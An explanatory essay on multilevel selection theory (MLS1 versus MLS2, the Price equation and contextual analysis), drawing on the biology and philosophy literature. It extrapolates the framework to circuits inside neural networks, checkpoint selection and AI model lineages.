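# Two kinds of multilevel selection in AI training runs and model populations

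## What do multilevel selection 1 and multilevel selection 2 mean?

In evolutionary biology, multilevel selection is the theory that natural selection can act at more than one level of organisation at once, including genes, cells, organisms, groups of organisms and whole species. Biologists measure a group's success under such selection in two ways. Multilevel selection 1, or MLS1, counts the offspring of the group's members. Multilevel selection 2, or MLS2, counts the new groups that the group produces, and a group can do well on one measure but poorly on the other.

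AI systems also consist of parts inside wholes. A neural network contains smaller mechanisms, developers save many versions of a network and keep a few, and new models often start from old ones. If something like natural selection acts on any of these, the level at which it acts affects where a goal could form, whether in part of a network, in a whole model, or across a family of models. Few people have applied the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 to AI training, so the connection is largely inferred from biology.

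### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations (heritability of fitness). As long as all three hold, the population evolves. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha illustrates the principles with zebras in *The Units and Levels of Selection*. Some zebras ran faster than others, and the fast ones escaped predators more often and so left more offspring. Those offspring tended to be fast too, so the population's average speed rose.

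The principles require a correlation between parent and offspring but no particular mechanism behind it. Lewontin allowed that it might come through genes, the cytoplasm of the cell or culture. The principles also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The principles don't mention organisms either. If "individual" is replaced with "population", they describe how one population gains on the others in its species. Lewontin thought the same substitution worked for anything from prebiotic molecules to ecosystems.

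Requiring reproduction and heredity rules some things out. On one account of the origin of life that Lewontin discusses, the earliest complex molecules all formed by chance reactions, and none served as a template for others like itself. Natural selection could not act on these molecules because they had no reproduction or heredity. It could act on the RNA molecules in test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who supplied the RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original RNA every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Selection was possible without any organisms because the molecules were copied, and lasting a long time without being copied would not have been enough.

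Because the conditions can hold at several levels, selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles in the cytoplasm suppress the copying of normal ones. The abnormal particles become more common inside a mould that has both kinds, but a mould with only abnormal particles dies, so selection among moulds favours the normal kind. In house mice, selection acts at three levels. Certain gene variants get into more than half of the successful sperm of a male that carries one copy, but they kill or sterilise mice that carry two. A sterilising variant can also wipe out a small population if every mouse in it comes to carry two copies.

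In 1970 Lewontin complained that biologists had plenty of theory about selection above and below the organism but almost no direct evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) reports that laboratory, field and animal breeding experiments have since shown selection among groups to be highly effective at producing evolutionary change. It also points out that a population of groups that meets Lewontin's three conditions will change, but the groups will not necessarily acquire adaptations, meaning features that serve the group.

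### Two counts of a group's success

Biologists call a lower-level unit a particle and the higher-level unit it belongs to a collective. A cell is a particle in a collective, the animal, and the animal may itself be a particle in a herd.

The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished the two kinds of multilevel selection in 1988. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) summarises the distinction: in multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), membership of a group affects the fitness of the entities inside it, whereas in multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), the fitness belongs to the group itself. Damuth and Heisler thought that biologists with different goals had been talking past each other, and complained that the confusion had "generated needless controversy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).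 Biologists studying living populations mostly wanted to know how life in a group changes the prospects of individuals, while those studying fossils wanted to know why some kinds of species multiply and others die out.

Altruism is the usual illustration of MLS1. An altruist helps others at a cost to itself, so it does worse than the selfish members of its group. But groups with many altruists tend to outproduce groups with few, and *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that this difference can let altruism spread. In an invented example, two groups have ten members each. Group A has eight altruists and two selfish members, and group B has two altruists and eight selfish members. Everyone gains from having altruists nearby, but each altruist gives up one offspring to provide the help. A selfish member leaves five offspring in A and two in B, while an altruist leaves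 four in A and one in B.

The share of altruists falls within each group, from 80% to 76% in A and from 20% to 11% in B. But it rises from 50% to 57% across the whole population, because A produced 42 offspring and B only 18.

Those two totals are the groups' fitness in the MLS1 sense, which can also be expressed as the average per member (4.2 and 1.8). The calculation doesn't depend on whether A founded any new groups. The result would be the same if both groups dissolved after breeding and their members mixed freely. MLS1 tracks particles, here the proportion of individuals that are altruistic. It treats the group as part of each individual's environment, like the climate.

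The standard example of MLS2 is a set of species that split at different rates. Suppose a widespread species maintains a population of ten million for a very long time and never splits, while a patchily distributed species never exceeds fifty thousand but gives rise to four daughter species, each as patchy as its parent. The widespread species has far more organisms, but the patchy one produces more species, and if the pattern continues, patchy species will make up a growing share of all species. This can happen even if patchiness doesn't benefit any individual organism. MLS2 therefore counts particles and collectives separately, and it requires Lewontin's three conditions to hold among the collectives. In this case, species must differ, the differences must affect how often they split or die out, and daughter species must resemble their parents.

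The MLS1 and MLS2 counts can differ even when two groups produce the same number of individuals. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, repeats Okasha's example of two groups that each produce twelve daughter individuals. One group's daughters form four groups of three, and the other's form three groups of four. The parent groups are equally fit on the MLS1 count, but the first is fitter on the MLS2 count, with four daughter groups to the other's three. Gardner would avoid choosing between the counts by scoring every group on its expected long-term genetic contribution, which is the same whether one adds up individuals or groups.

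Some authors distinguish MLS1 from MLS2 by how long collectives last. In *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, MLS1 involves temporary collectives that repeatedly dissolve into an unstructured population. MLS2 involves collectives that endure and reproduce, because only enduring collectives can reliably pass on information about themselves. This distinction fits the altruists and the species reasonably well, but how long a collective lasts is a separate question from whether success is counted in new members or new collectives. A long-lived group that never founds another group has no success under MLS2, though its members may have many offspring.

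The definitions are harder to apply to real cases such as cancer. Laplane and colleagues checked nine levels, from loose rings of DNA up to insect colonies, for variation, heritability and differences in fitness. Cells, mitochondria, organisms and colonies met all three conditions. Four other levels showed heritable variation, but it was unclear whether that variation affected fitness. For metastases, the secondary tumours that form when a cancer spreads, both heritability and fitness differences were uncertain.

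Metastases could nonetheless fall under either kind of selection. Cancer cells often travel in clusters, and a cell may settle more easily if it brings neighbours along, which would be MLS1. A metastasis may also seed further metastases that inherit its ability to seed, which would be MLS2. Laplane and colleagues accept the MLS1 reading and leave the MLS2 reading open. Each new metastasis starts from only a few cells, which then evolve in a new tissue, so it may bear little resemblance to its parent. There may also have been too few generations for much change to accumulate. Finally, a trait that helps the cell here tends to help the cluster too, which makes it hard to tell how much each level contributes.

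A cancer's family tree can help test whether metastases reproduce. If metastases mostly produce other metastases, the secondary tumours should sit together on one branch. If the original tumour seeds each of them separately, they should be spread across many branches. The evidence so far leans towards a single branch, which supports reproduction by metastases but doesn't show how faithfully they inherit traits.

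### The parts and products of AI training

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the units after it. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a repeated cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the system makes predictions on a batch of examples and calculates the total loss. In the backward pass, it works out whether increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts the weight in that direction. A multiplier called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments. Each round of adjustment is a gradient step, and a training run is one continuous process of adjusting a single model's weights, often over many steps.

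In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts and receives rewards instead of being shown the right answers. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect.

A circuit is a group of weights inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as spotting that a phrase has occurred earlier in a text and predicting that it will continue the same way. A circuit's influence is how much the model's outputs change when a researcher removes it. (Google's glossary describes a related test, ablation, in which the engineer also retrains the model without the missing part. That measures something else, namely how well the model can manage once it has had a chance to compensate.)

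A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of a training run. According to the technology site Envisioning, developers save checkpoints at fixed intervals or whenever a performance measure reaches a new best, and they may stop a run once performance levels off and deploy the best checkpoint.

### Three pairings to test

Programmers have deliberately built multilevel selection into software. Evolutionary algorithms breed candidate solutions, and *Epigenetic opportunities for evolutionary computation* describes one, MLSGA, that selects among individual solutions and among sub-populations of them. In that algorithm, the programmer decides what the particles and collectives are and how each reproduces. Ordinary AI training has no predefined particles or collectives, so the pairings below extrapolate from definitions that biologists wrote for living things.

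Within a single network during one training run, the particle is a circuit and the collective is the network. Each gradient step can leave some circuits with more influence over the outputs and others with less. On the most lenient reading, a circuit's offspring is the same circuit one step later, and its influence is measured instead of its number of copies. A stricter reading would require a second copy of the circuit that gets its structure from the first. For MLS2, the network itself would have to leave successors, and the only candidate within a single run is the same network after the next step.

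When a developer picks one of several checkpoints, each checkpoint is a collective, and the circuits it contains are its particles. An offspring collective would be whatever the developer makes from the chosen checkpoint, either a copy to deploy or the starting point of another training run. The circuits copied with it would be the offspring particles. Discarded checkpoints leave no offspring. These terms fit awkwardly when the checkpoints come from the same run, because they are the same network at different moments. Choosing between them may be more like choosing between an animal's younger and older self than between two animals.

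A longer view takes in models that give rise to further models. The particle is again a circuit and the collective is a model, but the offspring is now a new model that someone made from the old one. Such a chain is a model lineage. Developers have several ways to extend one: they can copy a model outright, train it further, merge its weights with those of another model, or distil it, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. (One could also shift everything up a level, with the model as particle and the family of models as collective, in which case an offspring would have to be a new family.)

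Distillation is the hard case for this pairing because the new model can learn the old one's behaviour without receiving any of its weights. By Lewontin's standard that need not matter, since he asked only for a correlation between parent and offspring, whatever produced it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more demanding notion, the philosopher James Griesemer's "reproducer", which centres on material that passes from parent to offspring and develops there. A model that someone copies and trains further inherits at least something like material, because it starts with its parent's weights, while a distilled model learns from its parent's answers.

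## How are the two kinds calculated, and are they different processes?

Biologists calculate both kinds of multilevel selection with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. The equation splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission, meaning any difference between parents and their offspring. It is true by the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population in which one can trace offspring to parents. Theorists have since extended it to learning algorithms.

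### The Price equation

*Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (Krupp, 2024) derives the equation with a little algebra. The derivation uses a population of asexual parents, numbered by an index i. Parent i has a trait value zᵢ, which could be a height in centimetres, or 1 if the parent cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. The population's average trait value is z̄, which in the second case is the share of cooperators. Parent i leaves wᵢ offspring, and the average parent leaves w̄. The offspring of parent i have an average trait value of zᵢ + Δzᵢ, so Δzᵢ is their average difference from their parent.

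Parents with many offspring contribute more to the next generation's average than parents with few. That new average, z̄′, is therefore

z̄′ = Avg[wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)] / w̄

where Avg is the average over all parents. Multiplying both sides by w̄ and then subtracting w̄z̄ gives

w̄Δz̄ = Avg(wᵢzᵢ) − w̄z̄ + Avg(wᵢΔzᵢ)

where Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first two terms on the right are the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is how statisticians define a covariance. So

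w̄Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + Avg(wᵢΔzᵢ)

This is the Price equation. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when individuals with high trait values tend to leave more offspring. The other is the transmission term, which is zero when offspring copy their parents exactly. Krupp divides everything by w̄ to get relative fitness, but whole numbers of offspring are easier to follow in an example.

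In 1972 Price extended the equation to populations divided into groups. Let zᵢⱼ and wᵢⱼ be the trait and the number of offspring of individual i in group j. The group's trait, Zⱼ, is the average trait of its members, and its fitness, Wⱼ, is their average number of offspring. If the groups are the same size and offspring copy their parents exactly, then

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + Avg[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)]

The first term is the covariance between the traits and fitnesses of whole groups. The second is the average, across groups, of the covariance between trait and fitness within each group. This is the MLS1 form of the equation because Wⱼ counts new individuals.

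For MLS2, groups take the place of individuals in the original equation. Let Yⱼ be the number of daughter groups that group j founds, and Ȳ the average of that number across groups. Let ΔZⱼ be the difference between the average trait of those daughter groups and the trait of group j itself. Then

ȲΔZ̄ = Cov(Yⱼ, Zⱼ) + Avg(YⱼΔZⱼ)

Here Z̄ is the average trait across groups, with each group counted once regardless of size. Individuals don't appear in this equation. Tracking selection among them requires a separate Price equation, and nothing in the mathematics links the w in that equation to the Y in this one. If defectors outbreed cooperators inside a group, the group's daughters will contain fewer cooperators than it did. This change counts as selection within groups in the MLS1 equation, but as imperfect transmission from parent group to daughter group in the MLS2 equation.

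### A worked example

Suppose there are two groups of four, each with some cooperators (the altruists described earlier, with trait value 1) and some defectors (the selfish members, with trait value 0).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 cooperators, 1 defector | 1 cooperator, 3 defectors |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 4 | 2 |
| Offspring of each defector | 5 | 3 |
| Group trait, Z | 0.75 | 0.25 |
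| Average offspring per member, W | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 12 of 17 (0.706) | 2 of 11 (0.182) |
| Daughter groups, Y | 1 | 3 |

The average trait is 0.5 and the average fitness is 3.5. Group A is 0.25 above the average trait and 0.75 above the average fitness, and Group B is below both averages by the same amounts. The product of the two differences is 0.1875 for each group, so the covariance between groups is +0.1875.

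In group A, the average of trait times fitness is 12/4, or 3. The product of the averages is 0.75 × 4.25, or 3.1875, so the covariance is −0.1875. The covariance in group B is also −0.1875. The two terms of the MLS1 equation therefore cancel, and the share of cooperators stays at 0.5. Counting the offspring confirms this, since 14 of the 28 are cooperators.

Now suppose that A's 17 offspring stay together as one daughter group while B's 11 split into three, and that B's daughter groups have, on average, the same mix as B's offspring. The covariance between Y and Z is −0.25, and dividing it by 2, the average number of daughter groups per parent group, gives a selection term of −0.125. The share of cooperators also drops by 0.044 between A and its daughter and by 0.068 between B and its daughters. Averaging these drops, weighted by the number of daughter groups, gives a transmission term of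 about −0.062. Together, the two terms lower the average group trait from 0.5 to about 0.313.

Both calculations describe the same 28 births. Half the individuals in the new generation are cooperators, but most of the cooperators live in one large group, which the second calculation weights the same as each of B's three small groups. The first figure shows how common cooperation has become, while the second shows what a typical group is like.

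How much of the change in the typical group counts as selection depends partly on how the terms are defined. Both terms on the right of the Price equation contain fitness, so, as Krupp points out, changing the selection term is likely to change the transmission term too. Pairing fitness with the offspring's traits instead of the parents' removes it from the transmission term. For the two groups above, that gives −0.131 for selection and −0.056 for transmission, with the same total. But this version doesn't separate the two cleanly either, because the selection term then includes some of the difference between parents and offspring.

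### Cross-level byproducts

Price and the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton interpreted the between-group term of the MLS1 equation as the effect of group selection and the within-group term as the effect of individual selection. This interpretation, which can be called the Price method, goes wrong in a case that Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In this case, some organisms are fitter because they are tall, regardless of who else is in their group.

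Suppose, for example, that a tall organism always leaves four offspring and a short one always leaves two. One group has three tall members and one short, and another has one tall and three short. The first group averages 3.5 offspring per member and the second 2.5. The between-group term is +0.125, a quarter of the total of 0.5, but the first group does better only because it contains more tall organisms. Moving an organism from one group to the other would not change how many offspring it leaves. This is a cross-level byproduct, an apparent link between trait and fitness at one level that comes from selection at another.

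Heisler and Damuth proposed a remedy from the social sciences called contextual analysis. It treats the group's average trait as a further fact about each member, like the average income of the neighbourhood a person lives in. A researcher then fits a regression that predicts each individual's fitness from both traits at once:

wᵢⱼ = α + β₁zᵢⱼ + β₂Zⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here α is a baseline and eᵢⱼ is the prediction error. β₁ measures how fitness varies with an individual's own trait when the group's trait is held constant, and β₂ measures how it varies with the group's trait when the individual's own trait is held constant. The total effect of selection, w̄Δz̄, is β₁Var(zᵢⱼ) + β₂Var(Zⱼ), where Var is the variance. Heisler and Damuth held that group selection requires β₂ to differ from zero. For the tall and short organisms, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0, so the false group effect disappears.

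For the cooperators and defectors, a baseline of 2 with β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 4 predicts the fitness of all eight individuals exactly. Cooperating reduces an individual's number of offspring by one, while being grouped with cooperators increases it. Multiplying β₁ by the variance among individuals (0.25) and β₂ by the variance among groups (0.0625) gives −0.25 for individual selection and +0.25 for group selection. The Price method gave −0.1875 and +0.1875. The totals agree, but both effects are smaller under the Price method because group A has more cooperators, and their lost offspring lower its average fitness and so reduce the covariance between groups. Contextual analysis assigns the whole loss to individual selection.

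In other cases the methods give different answers about whether any group selection is happening. Okasha describes fifty organisms, some large and some small, in five groups of ten. Limited resources restrict every group to exactly twenty offspring, and the large members produce more than their share. Since all the groups are equally fit, the Price method gives a between-group term of zero. But how many offspring an organism has still depends heavily on its group. A small organism has none in a group with nine large organisms, and about 1.6 in a group with only one large organism. The share of small organisms falls by 0.21, from 0.50 to 0.29. The Price method attributes the whole decline to individual selection, while under contextual analysis individual selection lowers the share by 0.35 and group selection raises it by 0.14.

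Okasha prefers contextual analysis here, though he grants that its result sounds odd, because Lewontin's principles seem to require differences in fitness at whatever level selection acts, and these groups don't differ in fitness. He answers that the requirement certainly holds for groups under MLS2, but that whether it holds under MLS1 is the very point on which the two methods differ. The biologist Charles Goodnight also defends the contextual result, arguing that the groups are equally fit because group selection exactly cancels the effect of individual selection on them. Krupp replies that the fixed supply of resources already explains why the groups are equal.

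A stricter definition of a group removes some of the disagreement. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson count individuals as members of the same group only if they affect one another's fitness through the trait in question. Under this definition, tall organisms that don't affect their neighbours don't form groups, so the Price method has no groups to compare. But the definition doesn't help with the large and small organisms, which do affect one another.

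Contextual analysis can also miss selection among collectives. Krupp shows this with another of Okasha's cases, in which the particles are variants of a gene, A and B, and the collectives are organisms that each carry two copies of the gene. An organism with two As passes on 16 copies, one with an A and a B passes on 12, and one with two Bs passes on 8. In the mixed organism, 8 of the 12 copies are A, so an A leaves 8 copies whatever its partner, and a B always leaves 4. Because the partner seems to make no difference, contextual analysis detects no selection among organisms. But organisms with more As do reproduce more, and the As they carry benefit. An A that shares an organism with a B loses some of this benefit, but it makes up the loss exactly by getting more than half of the copies.

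These numbers have the same form as those for the tall and short organisms, where zero was the right answer. In both cases one type leaves twice as many offspring as the other, whichever types are in the group. The causes differ, but you can't distinguish the two cases by any calculation based only on traits and offspring. Krupp concludes that researchers need to know what causes what before they choose a statistical method. People who study neural networks may have an advantage, because they can remove part of a network and observe the effect directly.

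Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, argues that the Price method suits MLS2 but not MLS1, and that contextual analysis can withstand Okasha's problem cases. But in some of those cases, Earnshaw finds no definite answer to how much of the selection took place among groups. If the effect of an individual's trait depends on the group's trait, it may be impossible to divide selection into levels. Philosophers also disagree about whether the Price equation can represent causes. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises a causal reading by Okasha and the philosopher Jun Otsuka because it sets aside hidden common causes for simplicity. Such causes would make the effects impossible to estimate.

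### One process or two?

Philosophers disagree about why the two counts can differ. Either two different things are happening, or biologists have two ways of describing one thing.

Okasha takes the first view, and Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, quotes him as calling MLS1 and MLS2 "causal processes which either do or do not occur". Okasha's main evidence is the evolution of multicellular life. When single cells first began living in clumps, a clump's success was the same whether one counted the cells or the new clumps it produced. As the clumps became more organised, the two counts differed but stayed in proportion. Eventually some cells specialised in reproduction while others maintained the body, and success in making organisms no longer depended on success in making cells. On Okasha's account, MLS2 had by then replaced MLS1.

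The philosopher Ken Waters objected that Okasha was unclear about whether he meant two processes or two ways of modelling one. Waters preferred to treat the equations as a toolbox from which biologists take whatever suits the problem, and saw no reason to expect one correct way of dividing up the causes. In *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha accepted many of his critics' points but not this one. "I insist that the difference is factual," he wrote, though he allowed that a biologist's interests may determine which process to study.

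Bourrat agrees with Waters and argues the point in detail, starting from the claim that a collective is nothing over and above its particles. Two animals made entirely of cells can't differ unless their cells differ or are arranged differently. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. Anyone who denies it must believe that collectives have some properties with no physical basis.

Bourrat defines fitness as an entity's expected long-run success in a particular environment, whether the entity is a particle or a collective. By this definition, the number of offspring in one generation, which the worked example used as fitness, is at best an estimate.

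Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, then adds that each collective can hold only so many particles. Given this limit, it would be absurd for altruistic particles to take over a population while the collectives they belong to die out, because altruists can spread through the population only by filling more and more collectives. So some rule must connect the long-run success of particles with the long-run number of collectives, even if nobody has worked out what it is.

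In the example of cooperators and defectors, group A founded fewer daughter groups than B only because its one daughter was allowed to have 17 members. If every group had to have four, A's 17 offspring would make 4.25 groups and B's 11 would make 2.75. These are the values of W in the MLS1 calculation. Putting them into the MLS2 equation gives +0.1875 for selection and −0.1875 for transmission (before dividing by the average number of daughter groups), and the average group's trait stays at 0.5. With group size fixed, the MLS2 equation becomes the MLS1 equation, except that selection within groups appears as transmission.

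If the rule exists, the two counts can disagree only when at least one of them is a poor estimate of long-run fitness. Bourrat expresses this by adding an error to the observed fitness of each particle. In a simplified version of the notation, let a particle's true fitness be wᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the error, and let Dⱼ be the average error in group j. With groups of equal size, Yⱼ is then Wⱼ + Dⱼ. Substituting this into the MLS2 equation gives

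ȲΔZ̄ = Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + Avg[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + Cov(Dⱼ, Zⱼ) + Avg[Covⱼ(dᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)]

The first two terms on the right are the MLS1 equation. The other two contain only errors, so they are zero when the errors are zero. Bourrat's own version uses relative fitness and has four error terms. The conclusion is that MLS1 and MLS2 are two incomplete perspectives on one process.

The errors arise when biologists measure fitness in different environments, or over different lengths of time, at the two levels. Bourrat had already made this complaint about Okasha's account in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*. A biologist who measures the success of cells over a short period and that of organisms over a long one may mistake the difference in measurement for two separate processes of selection.

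Bourrat still thinks the distinction is useful. If a biologist can count organisms but can't follow their cells, MLS2 is the only practical choice. MLS1 is more useful for studying what happens among the cells, because it keeps information that MLS2 combines into a single transmission term.

### Okasha's reply and the exceptions

Okasha considered the argument from supervenience in his 2006 book, before Bourrat developed it. He accepts that selection among collectives depends on what their particles do, but denies that it must depend on selection among the particles. For example, an organism's success might depend on how its cells are arranged or how well they cooperate, but not on how many descendants the cells leave. Okasha observes that the fitness of organisms like humans doesn't depend on how many cells they have. Sober agrees with him on the general point.

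Bourrat responds that if Okasha is right, it should be possible to change the fitness of one particle without changing the fitness of its collective. This is easy over a single generation, since a body can gain cells without producing more children. Bourrat holds that it is impossible over the long run if collectives have a maximum size, but grants that Okasha's reply would succeed if fitness were not a long-run property. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long a period "fitness" covers.

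Physicists separate gravity and friction when a ball rolls down a hill, even though the forces are connected. One might argue that biologists can separate levels of selection in the same way, but Bourrat answers that gravity and friction act on the ball at a single level. A closer comparison would be between the friction on the whole ball and the combined friction on its atoms, which nobody thinks could vary independently.

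The worked example supports Bourrat on this point. If the three cooperators in group A leave five offspring each instead of four, the average covariance within groups shrinks from −0.1875 to about −0.094. The covariance between groups also rises, from +0.1875 to about +0.281, because A's average fitness has gone up. Bourrat concludes that neither the MLS1 equation nor contextual analysis measures selection at one level independently of selection at the other, and he proposes a different way of splitting the Price equation.

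Bourrat's argument has two exceptions. One is a population in which collectives have no size limit and small collectives are no worse than large ones at founding new collectives. Bourrat imagines one type of collective that always leaves two daughters and triples its particles, and another that leaves three daughters but only doubles its particles. The first type is fitter if we count particles, but the second is fitter if we count collectives. This couldn't continue in ordinary organisms, because if a collective of the second type began with 100 particles, its descendants would average less than one particle each after twelve generations.

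Species are the most plausible real example, because a species with a thousand members is no less a species than one with ten million. MLS1 and MLS2 would then really differ for the widespread and patchy species described earlier. But in the long run, small species may be more likely to die out and less likely to split, which would make the two counts agree again. Bourrat leaves it to biologists to find out whether this happens.

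The other exception applies when collectives contain something besides the particles a biologist is counting. The number of particles and the number of collectives can then vary separately. Bourrat doesn't see this as a problem for the argument, because the biologist has chosen to study things that only partly overlap. Separate variation would be no more surprising than finding that selection works differently in two separate populations.

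Gardner and Okasha also disagree about which timescale matters in cancer. Gardner (2024) argues in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer* that selection on cells and selection on organisms do not conflict in cancer, because the cancer cells die with the patient and so contribute almost nothing to future generations, however fast they multiply. In a published reply, Okasha distinguishes a single process of multilevel selection, in which both levels contribute to the same evolutionary change, from several processes of single-level selection. These produce separate changes, usually over different timescales, though one process may affect another. He accepts that cancer involves several processes, but not that this rules out a conflict between cell and organism.

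None of these authors discusses neural networks, so applying their arguments to AI is an extrapolation. Unlike a cancer cell's gains, the influence a circuit gains during training passes to any model copied from the final weights. Changes inside a network and choices between networks could therefore contribute to the same change, as Okasha's single process requires. Networks also have a fixed number of weights, so Bourrat's limit on size seems to hold. But researchers have identified circuits for only part of what a large network does, so a count of known circuits would fall under the exception for incomplete overlap.

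Even if Bourrat is right about the long run, AI model lineages may not have lasted that long. A lineage may contain only a few generations, and developers often change the data and training methods between them. Counting circuits and counting models could therefore give conflicting results for the whole life of a lineage.

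## When does selection build adaptations of the whole rather than of its parts?

A group can outproduce its neighbours without having any feature that evolved to help groups. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George Williams reserved the term group adaptation for features that evolved because they benefit the group. A feature that evolved for some other reason but happens to help the group is only a fortuitous group benefit.

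### Fast deer and fast herds

*Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012) discusses Williams's contrast between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. If fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones, deer will evolve to run fast, and a herd of fast deer will lose few members. The herd benefits, but speed spread because it helped each deer. A fleet herd would need something more, such as a way of moving together that lets the slowest deer keep up, and this would have to have spread because herds with it did better than herds without it.

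Williams thought most successful groups were like the herd of fleet deer. In a passage that Krupp quotes, he explained benefits to groups as "statistical summations of the effects of individual adaptations", and added that such sums could never raise a group's fitness as high as real organisation could.

Krupp also borrows an example from Sober. A toy contains large white marbles, small grey marbles, and a divider with holes that only the small ones fit through. After enough shaking, all the grey marbles are on one side. The toy has sorted the marbles by colour, but only because colour goes with size, and painting a marble wouldn't change where it ended up. Similarly, a difference in success between two herds can be a cross-level byproduct, as it was between the groups of tall and short organisms.

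Heritable differences in fitness between groups also don't show whether selection is building adaptations of the group or of its members. Herds of deer could differ in this way simply because fast deer have fast fawns. *Design for an Individual* cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's warning that such differences show only that a group is a unit of selection or is composed of such units.

### When a group resembles an agent with a goal

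In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen worked out when biologists can treat a group as if it were an agent trying to maximise something. They borrowed from economics the optimisation program, which consists of a strategy, the set of available strategies, and a function that scores each one. In their model the group is the agent, and its strategy is its phenotype, meaning its observable features and behaviour. Its score is the average number of offspring its members can expect, which is the MLS1 measure of group fitness.

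One can write down such a program for any group, including one whose members constantly undermine each other. Gardner and Grafen therefore looked for six links between groups' scores and changes in gene frequencies. If the links hold, natural selection pushes groups towards higher scores, and the comparison with an agent is justified.

| Link | Clonal groups | Groups with no internal competition | Groups whose members differ and compete |
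|---|---|---|---|
| If every group has the best possible phenotype, no gene changes in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If every group has the best possible phenotype, no new variant can spread | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short of the best, no gene changes in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short of the best, some new variant could spread | Holds | Fails | Fails |
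| If groups have different scores, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with the group's relative score | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, every group has the best possible phenotype | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Most of the links depend on removing the within-group term from Price's equation for groups. In a clonal group that term is zero because the members have no genetic differences for selection to act on. It is also zero if every member has the same expected number of offspring, which Gardner and Grafen call repression of competition. In both cases a gene can spread only by being in groups that reproduce more than others.

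The cooperators and defectors from the earlier example, now in groups of eight, show what goes wrong otherwise. Each individual still leaves two offspring, minus one if it cooperates, plus four times the share of cooperators in its group. In a population of cooperators, everyone leaves five offspring, which is the highest average a group can reach. If one member of a group is a defector, the group's average falls to 4.625, but the defector leaves 5.5. Defectors can therefore invade a population in which every group is already doing as well as it can, which breaks the second link.

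The fourth link fails under repressed competition for a different reason. The best phenotype might require two kinds of member, and if both are rare, they may never end up in the same group. Clonal groups avoid this problem because one new genotype is enough to change the whole group.

Gardner and Grafen grant that no real species completely eliminates selection within groups. They point out that the theory of individual adaptation idealises too, by assuming that genes are transmitted fairly, when some genes bias transmission in their own favour. They suggest thinking in terms of group adaptation where selection within groups is negligible. Honeybees may meet this condition for most traits, because workers police one another's reproduction, but most species do not.

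Policing itself therefore isn't a group adaptation. A colony can't evolve features for its own good until something has suppressed the conflict inside it, so whatever suppressed the conflict must have evolved for another reason. For example, worker bees may police each other because doing so helps their closer relatives. Even sterile workers can conflict with the queen over the ratio of male to female offspring, so worker sterility alone doesn't show that a colony can evolve group adaptations.

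### Objections and an extension to insect colonies

Okasha and Paternotte accept the general approach, but they object that some groups pass for the wrong reason. For example, aphids in a clonal group with no social life have identical genes, so all six links can hold. But the group has no organisation, and any success it has is the sum of what each aphid does alone. Williams would have called this a fortuitous benefit. Contextual analysis, which separates the effect of an individual's trait from the effect of its group's trait, is meant for such cases, but it can't be applied to clones, because each individual's trait equals the group's average and no regression can separate the two. A biologist would instead need to know how the aphids affect one another.

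They also doubt that the failure of the fourth link is a problem specific to groups. An individual may need several mutations at once to reach a better phenotype, and the theory of individual adaptation simply assumes that these mutations can occur together.

Another objection concerns what counts as selection. Suppose competition is repressed in groups of four, and groups with two A members and two B members do better than groups with four of either. If the two uniform kinds of group do equally well, neither A nor B becomes more common, even though groups differ in fitness. The fifth link then fails if only the genetic variants actually present count. If variants that could exist also count, that problem disappears, but clonal groups fail the first and third links whenever some members do better than others. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the two readings, so they leave open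 whether clones or groups with repressed competition are the better candidates.

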